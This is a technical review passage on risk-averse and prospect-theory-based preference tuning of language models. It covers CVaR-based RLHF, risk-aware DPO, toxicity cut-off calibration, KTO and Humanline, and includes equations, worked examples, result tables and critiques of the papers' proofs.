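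$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid R\le q_\alpha(R)\big]$$

where $R$ is the return, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and $q_\alpha$ cuts off the lowest share $\alpha$ of returns. Because $R$ is a reward, the worst outcomes are now the lowest. In practice, the policy writes a batch of outputs and trains only on those with the lowest returns. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, that is 20 outputs in every 100.

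A model trained this way from the beginning would rarely have a good answer to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore started with a model trained on positive text, used whole batches at first, and then gradually dropped the better outputs.

They tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to continue negative film reviews in a positive way and toxic comments in a harmless way. The scores are averages for the most difficult prompts, and higher is better:

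| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews is the largest but also the least certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three training runs. The gains on the comments are several times the variation between runs. Perplexity on good reviews, a measure of how poorly a model predicts them, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. With GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, the review score improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

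This procedure compares answers across different prompts, so it mostly selects difficult prompts. An answer to a harmless prompt may be unusually bad for that prompt and still not be selected, because every answer to a toxic prompt scores lower. The experiments are therefore more direct evidence of better handling of toxic prompts than of fewer rare failures on harmless ones.

### Choosing the level of caution later

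Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to the possible answers to each prompt, and trained one model for many levels of caution. The model receives $\alpha$ along with the prompt $x$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y;\alpha)\big)\big]$$

where $Y$ is an answer the model gives at that level and $G$ is its reward minus the drift penalty. A user can then ask for more caution with medical advice than with a story, without a separate model for each.

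Instead of sorting outputs, they used another expression for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For five equally likely rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the best threshold $\eta$ is 2. Only the reward of 1 falls below it, so the average shortfall across all five rewards is 0.2. The result is 2 − 0.2/0.4 = 1.5, which is the average of the two worst rewards. A second network learns to predict the threshold for each prompt and level.

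Liu, Wu and colleagues trained the model at $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, and the adjustable version added about 1 per cent to its size. On a task based on avoiding harmful answers, the CVaR scores were as follows, with standard deviations of about 0.2:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
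|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately for each level tested | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Trained only on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Trained only on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The adjustable model nearly matches those trained for a single level, but so does the model trained only on the worst 10 per cent. This suggests that maximum caution barely reduces performance on this task, so there is little need to adjust it. The film-review task gives a better case for adjustment, because the most cautious model scored 0.79 on the worst 80 per cent of answers and the adjustable one scored 0.90, though the standard deviations were at least 0.2.

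These scores came from the same reward models used in training, so Liu, Wu and colleagues also used another language model to compare the answers. On the harmfulness task, it chose the separately trained models' answers in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons, so the adjustable model was again slightly behind. The researchers acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed.

### The risk of drifting from the reference model

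Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, were concerned with a different risk, that training on preferences damages abilities the reference model already has. They mention people's biased perception of uncertain events as another source of risk in training on preferences, but set it aside. Their loss adds a term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u-\delta)\big],\qquad \delta=\beta\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]$$

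Here $u$ is $\beta$ times DPO's difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. $D(y)$ measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model over an answer $y$. It applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the changes in the probabilities of possible next tokens at each position, then sums the results. Replacing the risk measure with an ordinary average would give the KL divergence at each position.

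The loss falls when drift along the rejected answer decreases, but also when drift along the preferred answer increases. A second version removes the incentive to increase the preferred answer's drift by treating that drift as a constant during each update.

Zhang and colleagues report less drift than earlier methods, and similar or better accuracy in telling preferred answers from rejected ones, on film reviews and dialogues with an assistant. They also used an automatic judge to compare the trained models' answers with GPT-4's, adjusting for length. The second version won 55.7 per cent of these comparisons and the first 53.9, compared with 53.0 for the best earlier method, 50.2 for KTO and 44.7 for DPO. The trained models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so winning more than half the comparisons with GPT-4 probably means the judge was weak. The order of the methods is more informative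 than the percentages, but it depends on the same judge.

### Setting a cut-off without retraining

A developer can also leave the training objective alone and apply the weights afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) compared two ways of building classifiers. One trained them on a loss weighted by how much people mind each kind of error, and the other used ordinary training and then applied the same weights. The second did better, even when measured by the weighted loss. According to the paper, weighting the loss makes it harder for the classifier to learn accurate probabilities, which it needs before it can take people's priorities into account. These weights represent how serious each error is, not distorted probabilities, but the result is a reason not to assume that human priorities are best built into the training objective.

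Chen and colleagues control a language model's worst outputs in this way. An automatic scorer rates each answer's toxicity, and the system generates answers until one scores below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, they collect several answers to each of many prompts and get human ratings for them. For each possible cut-off, they find the worst human rating for each prompt among the answers that would pass, then calculate the CVaR or another distortion risk measure of those ratings. They add a margin for sampling error and choose the highest cut-off at which the total stays within a chosen limit, provided it also does so at every lower cut-off.

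An automatic scorer that predicts human ratings poorly doesn't break the guarantee, but it rejects more acceptable answers. If one answer in four passes, the system needs four attempts on average. The guarantee for Chen and colleagues' preferred version holds only as the number of rated prompts becomes large, and only for new prompts of the same kind.

They tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, using 60 per cent to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. An existing toxicity classifier supplied the ratings in place of people, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the automatic scorer. For the worst 50, 25 and 10 per cent of prompts, average toxicity stayed below the limits they had set, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preferred version needed fewer attempts than two more conservative ones, and the number fell as the scorer agreed better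 with the ratings.

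## Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) keeps prospect theory's reference point and value function but omits its weighting curve, the only one of the three that Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar kept. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for feedback in which a person marks a single output as good or bad, for example with a thumbs-up. Such marks are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons, but DPO cannot use them directly because it needs two outputs for the same prompt.

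### A log-ratio in place of money

KTO treats an output's log-ratio, $h(x,y)$, as the outcome, instead of a sum of money. An answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of about 12 if each token has become 13 per cent more probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify the substitution partly by the result behind DPO, which ties an output's reward to its log-ratio. But that result holds for the best possible policy, which a policy in training has not reached.

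The reference point is an average log-ratio over some set of outputs. Comparisons alone cannot determine it, because adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this shift can still change how much people value the outputs, and conclude that a method can fit preferences perfectly without maximising human utility. However, their proof holds the reference point fixed. If the reference point is the average of the same scores, it shifts by the same constant and all gains and losses stay the same.

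### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues noticed that some existing methods already fit this scheme, and they defined a family of "human-aware losses" to include them. A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\;v\big(h(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[h(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C,\qquad a_{x,y}\in\{-1,+1\}$$

where the log-ratios may be rescaled, $Q$ is the set of outputs that supplies the reference point, and $C$ is a constant. The sign $a$ is −1 for outputs whose value training should raise and +1 for those whose value it should lower.

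DPO fits the definition if the reference point is the log-ratio of the rejected output and $v(z)=\log\sigma(z)$. PPO fits it token by token, with a reference point of zero. Its $v$ exponentiates the log-ratio to recover the ratio $\rho$, then caps it at $1+\varepsilon$ for tokens with a positive advantage and keeps it from falling below $1-\varepsilon$ for tokens with a negative one.

The family is very broad. Ethayarajh and colleagues at first required $v$ to be concave for gains, as in prospect theory, but PPO's function curves upwards until it reaches the cap. The proof in their revised paper requires only that $v$ never decrease. A straight line or a curve with no loss aversion meets that condition, so belonging to the family is little evidence that a loss resembles human judgement.

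They also tested whether belonging to the family improves a method's results. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on three human-feedback datasets. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the dataset answers that models are normally trained to imitate. DPO and the offline variant of PPO did at least as well as two methods outside the family at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters. Two methods on each side are too few to attribute the difference to the shared form, since the methods differ in other ways too. The more useful result was that offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest, although its only rewards were +1 and −1, which suggested that labelling answers as good or bad might be enough.

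### The loss, term by term

For an output with a good or bad label, the KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-h(x,y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Subtracting $v$ from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss nonnegative. Training lowers the loss by raising the log-ratios of desirable outputs and lowering those of undesirable ones.

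The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the 1992 power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves are concave above the reference point and convex below it, but only the logistic levels off for large outcomes. A gain of 10 is worth 7.6 times as much as a gain of 1 on the 1992 curve, but only about twice as much on the logistic with $\beta$ = 1. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve level off sooner, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret as more risk aversion for gains and more risk-seeking for losses.

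The reference point $z_0$ is in principle the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs. Calculating it would require generating new outputs from the policy during training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to the next prompt and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If four pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2, $z_0$ is 2. KTO sets a negative average to zero because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

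If training makes every answer more probable regardless of the prompt, the mismatched answers become more probable too, which raises $z_0$. If a good output's reward rises from 12 to 17 while $z_0$ rises from 2 to 7, the difference is still 10 and the loss does not improve. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn what makes the output good. But each update treats $z_0$ as a constant, so a wasted step shows up only when the next loss is calculated.

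### One good output and one bad one

This example uses $\beta$ = 0.1, the usual setting in the experiments, with $z_0$ = 2 and both λs equal to 1. A good output with a log-ratio of 12 is 10 above the reference point. Its value is σ(0.1 × 10) = σ(1) = 0.73, so its loss is 0.27. A bad output with a log-ratio of −3 is 5 below the reference point. Its value is σ(0.1 × 5) = σ(0.5) = 0.62, so its loss is 0.38.

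How hard training pushes on an output depends on the slope of the curve, which is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$:

| Output | Log-ratio | Value | Loss | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20, upwards |
| Good | −38 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02, upwards |
| Bad | −3 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24, downwards |
| Bad | 42 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02, downwards |

The second and fourth outputs have the largest losses but almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a partial advantage. An output labeled good that the policy has made very improbable may be mislabeled, and KTO mostly ignores it. For the same reason, KTO may fail to learn from difficult examples with correct labels.

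### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on the same Pythia and Llama models, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad output for KTO. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains models to imitate good answers, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO models without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Both used DPO's default learning rate, although KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times that rate, so this choice did not favour KTO.

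The most striking results came from a model based on Mistral-7B and trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, KTO scored 53.5 and DPO 40.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6 and DPO 44.1. KTO did worse on TydiQA, a test of question answering in many languages, scoring 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

To test whether KTO had benefited from paired data, even though its loss ignores the pairing, the researchers kept only one output per prompt. The GSM8K score fell to 50.0, still ten points above the score for DPO, which had twice the data. They repeated the test with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, where keeping one output per prompt removed 72 per cent of the data. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the human-written ones in 63.1 per cent of comparisons,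 against 60.0 for DPO and 65.2 for KTO with all the data. These results show that KTO can learn without pairs, but the margins of error, at least 3.6 points on each figure, are too wide to show that it beats DPO when it does.

In another test, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on Llama-7B after 90 per cent of its good training examples were removed. People also compared the OpenAssistant models' answers with human-written ones. They preferred KTO's answers in 72.9 per cent of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1 per cent, a significant difference.

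### Comparisons since then

Later work has not found a general advantage of this size. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared seventeen methods in more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter model. They tested summaries and helpful or harmless answers, and tuned each method separately. The five methods they named as consistently the best included DPO but not KTO. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so the study did not compare the two losses on the same fixed data.

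Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did make that comparison, using Qwen 2.5 models and changing only the loss. The models trained on their own correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems they then solved:

| Parameters | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.97 | 33.81 |
| 1.5 billion | 49.08 | 51.15 |
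| 3 billion | 14.44 | 15.31 |
| 7 billion | 83.85 | 80.21 |

The scores at 3 billion parameters are low because the model often gave its answer in the wrong format. In a separate test at 1.5 billion, Li trained models with DPO and nineteen alternatives, running each method five times. None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. KTO averaged 50.48 per cent and DPO 49.76. Results varied by about 2 points between runs, so five runs cannot rule out a difference of 2 or 3 points, but a difference of 13.5 points should have been obvious. The training data differed from UltraFeedback, which may explain why the earlier gain did not reappear.

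KTO has done better than DPO in some safety tests. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. With OLMo-3-7B and no SFT, 76.5 per cent of the KTO model's answers were safe, compared with 58.1 per cent for DPO. DPO did better when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, starting with SFT on such summaries. An automatic judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to human ones 89.9 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 58.1 per cent on news articles, compared with 81.1 and 51.1 per cent for KTO.

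Researchers still choose KTO when feedback comes without pairs, and its ability to use such feedback does not depend on prospect theory. *ToolRec* (2026) gives this ability as KTO's main advantage for training an assistant that suggests queries on a user's device, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the KTO loss to training models that write code.

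### Changing the shape of the curve

Ethayarajh and colleagues also altered parts of KTO and retrained the Mistral-based model. These ablations are their most direct evidence that the form of the value function matters:

| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point ($z_0$ = 0) | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave for losses as well as gains | 42.5 | 43.2 |
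| Straight line ("risk-neutral") | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Good outputs given half the weight of bad ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good outputs given twice the weight of bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 problems. With so few problems, the 4-point drop when the reference point is removed could easily be chance.

The large collapse with a linear value function can be explained without psychology. A log-ratio can fall without limit, and a linear function's gradient lowers it with the same force however improbable a bad output has become. The logistic function levels off, so its gradient fades toward zero. Any function that levels off would limit the damage, whether or not it resembled the way people value gains and losses.

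The concave version replaces $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, the function in DPO. For the good output with a log-ratio of −38, the push strengthens from 0.02 to 0.98. This version should do worse if such outputs are often mislabeled or if fitting them disrupts the rest of the model. Like $\sigma$, the human value function flattens as losses grow, because people have diminishing sensitivity to losses, but the experiment only tests how this shape affects training.

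The change also adds loss aversion. From the reference point, a loss of 2 lowers $\log\sigma$ by about 2.5 times as much as a gain of 2 raises it, whereas $\sigma$ changes by the same amount in both cases. DPO's curve is therefore closer to human loss aversion than KTO's, but KTO scored lower when it used DPO's curve.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain learning from good and bad labels without prospect theory. They treat $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the score of a classifier that must tell good outputs from bad. With scores $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the preferred and rejected outputs, they prove that

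$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)\;<\;-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l)$$

for any threshold $\delta$. The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the ordinary loss of a classifier, so reducing the classifier's loss also pushes down a ceiling on DPO's. Each term on the right contains only one output, which is why the method doesn't need pairs.

The threshold $\delta$ serves as a reference point. If the preferred output scores 4 and the rejected output scores 2, the DPO loss is 0.13. With a threshold of zero, the classifier's loss is 2.15, nearly all of it from the rejected output, because its score is positive. With a threshold of 3, halfway between the scores, the classifier's loss falls to 0.63. Jung and colleagues therefore set $\delta$ midway between the average scores of good and bad outputs.

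They tested this on models with 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, KTO improved on the starting model by about half as much as DPO did. The classifier also trailed DPO with a threshold of zero, but moving the threshold improved it on both datasets and made it competitive with DPO. The classifier uses the curve $\log\sigma$, which did badly in KTO's ablation, so that curve is not generally worse for learning from single labels. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes it as an advantage that the classifier keeps learning from examples on which KTO's logistic would level off.

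### Where loss aversion went

Ethayarajh and colleagues set both λs to 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion. When they recommend other values, they advise keeping

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones and $\lambda_U$ = 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. Good outputs then have at least as much total weight as bad ones. Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 would imply a ratio of about 0.44. The nearest setting in the ablations gave good outputs half the weight of bad ones, and it reduced the score on BIG-Bench Hard by 22 points. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

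Descriptions of KTO often miss that its default weights don't make losses count more than gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, says that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, then lists equal default weights. Researchers who use KTO may keep those defaults, as *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) did in studying what models learn from preference pairs.

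Unequal λs would not reproduce loss aversion exactly either. In the 1992 value function, λ multiplies only outcomes below the reference point. In KTO, $\lambda_U$ multiplies the whole curve for outputs with a bad label. For any $\lambda_U$, a bad output 5 above the reference point is pushed as strongly as one 5 below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that good outputs should all end up above the reference point and bad ones below it, so the two kinds of λ would coincide after successful training. They acknowledge that this is not true during training, when the loss has its effect.

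In practice, the λs work as class weights, a standard way to stop the more common label from dominating training. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapt the loss to train simulated robots from recordings labelled safe or unsafe. They link their two weights to loss aversion but set them based on the numbers of safe and unsafe recordings.

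One of KTO's theoretical advantages depends on having no loss aversion. Suppose that 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the best DPO policy gives B more often than A if the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to give B as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update always moves towards A, the majority's choice, provided the two λs are equal. But if $\lambda_U$ is 2.25 times $\lambda_D$, then by the same calculation the first update moves towards B whenever the reference model is more than about three times as likely to give B as A.

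### The missing weighting function

Ethayarajh and colleagues left out the weighting function because people do not see the full distribution of a model's outputs. Humanline later tried to add it. A person who marks one answer as bad has no stated probability to overweight, but probabilities can have distorted effects even when people do not see them. Hertwig's participants sampled gambles by clicking, without seeing a distribution, and chose as if they underweighted rare outcomes.

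The same objection applies to KTO's reference point, which is an average over a distribution that people do not see. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend their batch estimate by arguing that people would also judge an answer against the outputs they had recently marked, whether or not those were typical. If so, people's experience of those outputs would be a reason to study how they weight outputs, not only where they place the reference point.

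KTO has no probability weighting function, so each example counts according to its share of the data and the λ for its label. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, it adds only one "undesirable" label in a thousand, and that label does not show how bad the answer was. The logistic function also limits how much any single output can contribute. KTO therefore has no counterpart to the lottery and insurance problems of 1979, in which a one-in-a-thousand chance mattered because the sum at stake was large.

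The value function is based on choices about money. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that it almost certainly differs from the way people judge text, and they leave the question of which value functions and reference points would fit to later research. Their experiments measured how well models performed after training with different value functions, but not how much a reader gains or loses when an answer becomes more probable.

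## Humanline: putting probability weighting into language-model training

Online training usually produces better language models than offline training, but it is slower and costs more. According to Liu and colleagues, online training works better partly because its samples are closer to what people expect a model to write. Ethayarajh, who had left the weighting function out of KTO, co-wrote *Humanline*, which aims to put it back. The paper links the human weighting curve to the clipping in PPO and GRPO and uses that link to design a way of training on older data.

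### The distribution that readers perceive

A policy gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Liu and colleagues suppose that readers have an implicit sense of these probabilities and distort them as people distort the chances of winning money. As in KTO, an answer's log-ratio serves as the gain or loss. The policy's worth to a reader is then the sum of each answer's value multiplied by its decision weight.

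Training for this quantity would ideally use examples in proportion to their decision weights. Let $\omega$ be the perceived distribution, $Q$ the distribution that supplies the examples, and $u$ the worth calculated from either one. If no value is larger in size than $\|v\|_\infty$, then

$$|u(\omega)-u(Q)|\le\|v\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

For example, if values are no larger than 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the two totals differ by at most 0.2. This limit requires a bounded value function, such as KTO's logistic, so it does not apply to the 1992 power function. It also requires weights that add up to 1, and decision weights for a mixture of gains and losses may not. Using the logistic and rescaling the weights would meet both requirements.

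The explanation of online training assumes that readers distort the current policy's own probabilities. If they do, samples from that policy should lie fairly close to the perceived distribution, while a fixed dataset may lie much further away. Liu and colleagues argue that good answers from a weaker model will tend to have lower log-ratios than the policy's own, and that good answers from a stronger model will tend to have higher ones.

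Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove online sampling is the better approximation, but they support this with the argument above and an illustrative graph. The bound does not compare two sources of data, and a simple calculation that is not in the paper shows that offline data can be closer to the human weights. Suppose a policy gives the better of two answers 10 per cent of the time, and both count as gains. On the 1992 curve, the better answer has a weight of 0.19. A fixed dataset that contains it 20 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.0006 from the human weights, compared with 0.034 for online samples. Liu and colleagues also regard online data as imperfect, because it reflects what the policy does rather than what people perceive.

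The Humanline researchers assume that the probability-weighting curve for money also applies to a model's outputs. They did not measure how people perceive those outputs, because they consider this intractable with so many possible outputs, and they list the assumption among the paper's limitations. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an article about the research, likewise presents prospect theory as one possible explanation. Readers might even underweight rare outputs rather than overweight them, because they learn from experience what a model tends to write.

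### From the weighting curve to a flatter distribution

Under rank-dependent weighting, an answer's weight depends on the total probability of all answers with more extreme log-ratios. Liu and colleagues assume this total is negligible, because only a tiny minority of possible outputs are good or bad enough to matter. The weight then depends only on the answer's own probability, $p$. For a long answer, $p$ is tiny and the denominator of the 1992 formula is close to 1, so the weight is about $p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma$ = 0.61, a 100-token answer with a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹ has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

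The assumption about ranks is the weak step because it can hold for an answer at the top of the ranking, but not for all answers at once, as their probabilities add up to 1. If the probabilities of better answers total 40 per cent, the 1992 curve gives the next answer a weight of about half its probability. The approximation instead multiplies the probability of the 100-token answer by more than 500 billion. Applying $w$ to each outcome's own probability also returns to the 1979 formula, which can violate dominance.

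Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives a flatter distribution. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 end up with 0.79 and 0.21. Developers can get the same effect on a single token by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, from 1 to about 1.64. Flattening gives every rare output more weight, however good or bad it is, whereas in cumulative prospect theory a rare outcome in the middle of the ranking usually loses weight.

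Liu and colleagues then apply the power to one token at a time, which can give a different result from flattening whole answers. For example, a policy's first token might lead half the time to one fixed answer and half the time to one of a hundred equally likely answers. Flattening whole answers raises the hundred's combined share to 86 per cent, while flattening each token keeps it at 50 per cent.

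### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. The ordinary version draws a token from the reference model and divides the policy's probability for that token by the reference model's to get a ratio $\rho$. Let $M$ be the largest such ratio for any token, and let $U$ be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The procedure rejects the token if $\rho<MU$, so it keeps the token with probability $\rho/M$. The kept tokens follow the policy's distribution.

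Liu and colleagues replace $U$ with $B=U^{1/\gamma}$, which follows a Beta($\gamma$, 1) distribution. With $\gamma$ = 0.61, $B$ averages 0.38, compared with 0.5 for $U$, so the procedure rejects fewer tokens. According to the paper, the remaining tokens follow the human weights.

The following check is not in *Humanline*, and it gives a different result. The chance that $B$ is below $\rho/M$ is $(\rho/M)^\gamma$. A token's share of the survivors is therefore proportional to

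$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\gamma}=\pi_\theta^{\,\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}$$

The paper derives human weights that are proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\,\gamma}$ alone. Its proof raises both probabilities in the ratio to the power $\gamma$, but it should raise only the policy's probability, because the tokens come from the undistorted reference model.

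For example, suppose the policy gives a common token probability 0.9 and a rare one 0.1, while the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios of policy to reference probability are then 1.125 and 0.5. Of 1,000 tokens drawn from the reference model, about 800 are common, and both sampling rules keep all of these. Ordinary rejection sampling keeps 44 per cent of the 200 rare tokens, or about 89, so they make up 10 per cent of the survivors, matching the policy. With $\gamma$ = 0.61, the altered rule keeps 61 per cent of the rare tokens, or about 122. They then make up 13 per cent of the survivors, well below the 21 per cent they would make up if shares were proportional to $p^\gamma$.

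The result also changes with the reference model, although the human weights should depend only on the policy:

| Reference model's probability for the rare token | Policy's probability | Share after the altered rule | Share implied by $p^\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The altered rule pulls the policy's probabilities towards the reference model's. A token loses weight if the reference model assigns it an even lower probability than the policy does, and keeps the same weight if the two probabilities are equal. The training method described below keeps the two models very close, so the altered rule would barely distort the policy's probabilities.

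The proof also assumes that the reference model generated the tokens, but offline data usually come from another source. If the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, the procedure is equally likely to keep every token, so a token that makes up 30 per cent of the dataset still makes up 30 per cent of the tokens kept. The procedure cannot turn such data into samples from the policy, with or without a human distortion.

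### Clipping as a limiting case

Replacing individual tokens could make an answer incoherent, so Liu and colleagues keep the rejected tokens in the text but prevent them from influencing the update. They also add a second test with the policy and reference model swapped, because a reader's expectations might come from either the current model or the previous one. Each test has its own Beta variable, whose two parameters are now both free. They call this procedure humanline sampling.

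They then prove that the clipped term in PPO and GRPO is a special case. The proof increases both parameters of each Beta variable while keeping its average fixed, which shrinks its spread. If the lower limit for the ratio should be 0.8 and the largest possible ratio is 2, the average must be 0.8/2 = 0.4. Beta(4, 6) and Beta(400, 600) both have this average, but their standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.015. In the limit, the random cut-off becomes fixed at 0.8. The other test produces a fixed upper limit in the same way, and tokens outside the range contribute nothing to the gradient.

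The proof is sound, but it does not use the human curve. A person is represented by a Beta($\gamma$, 1) variable with $\gamma$ at most 1, whereas the proof sends both parameters to infinity, a limit that can produce almost any pair of cut-offs. The theorem therefore shows that humanline sampling is broad enough to include fixed cut-offs, but not that clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 overweights rare outcomes as people do. Liu and colleagues also point out that PPO and GRPO keep an unclipped term, through which tokens outside the clipping range can still affect training.

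### Syncing and clipping

The training method, which Liu and colleagues call a humanline variant, makes two changes to an existing loss such as DPO, KTO or GRPO. The first, humanline syncing, copies the policy's parameters into the reference model every $k$ steps, after the loss calculation but before the policy update. With $k$ = 1, the reference model is always one update behind the policy.

The second change, humanline clipping, limits each token's ratio before the loss uses it. The logarithm of the ratio is usually limited to between −1.5 and 1.5, which keeps the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03, its ratio is 0.1 and the logarithm is −2.3, which clipping raises to −1.5. The clipped value still counts towards the answer's log-ratio, but it contributes nothing to the gradient. Humanline clipping therefore stops training from raising this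 token's probability again in a good answer, which PPO's own clip would allow. The humanline variant of GRPO applies both clips, one after the other.

Neither change uses $\gamma$ or the 1992 curve. Liu and colleagues chose the clipping range by trying several. Five ranges gave win rates between 22.6 and 24.8 per cent, with standard errors of about 1.3 points, so the result was not very sensitive to the range. The experiments do not show that any one range reflects human probability weighting better than the others.

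### Instruction-following results

The main experiments trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. The offline data came from UltraFeedback, with answers scored by a reward model called ArmoRM. For online training, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the same reward model picked the best and worst. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, adjusted for the length of the answers:

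| Loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online | Online, humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

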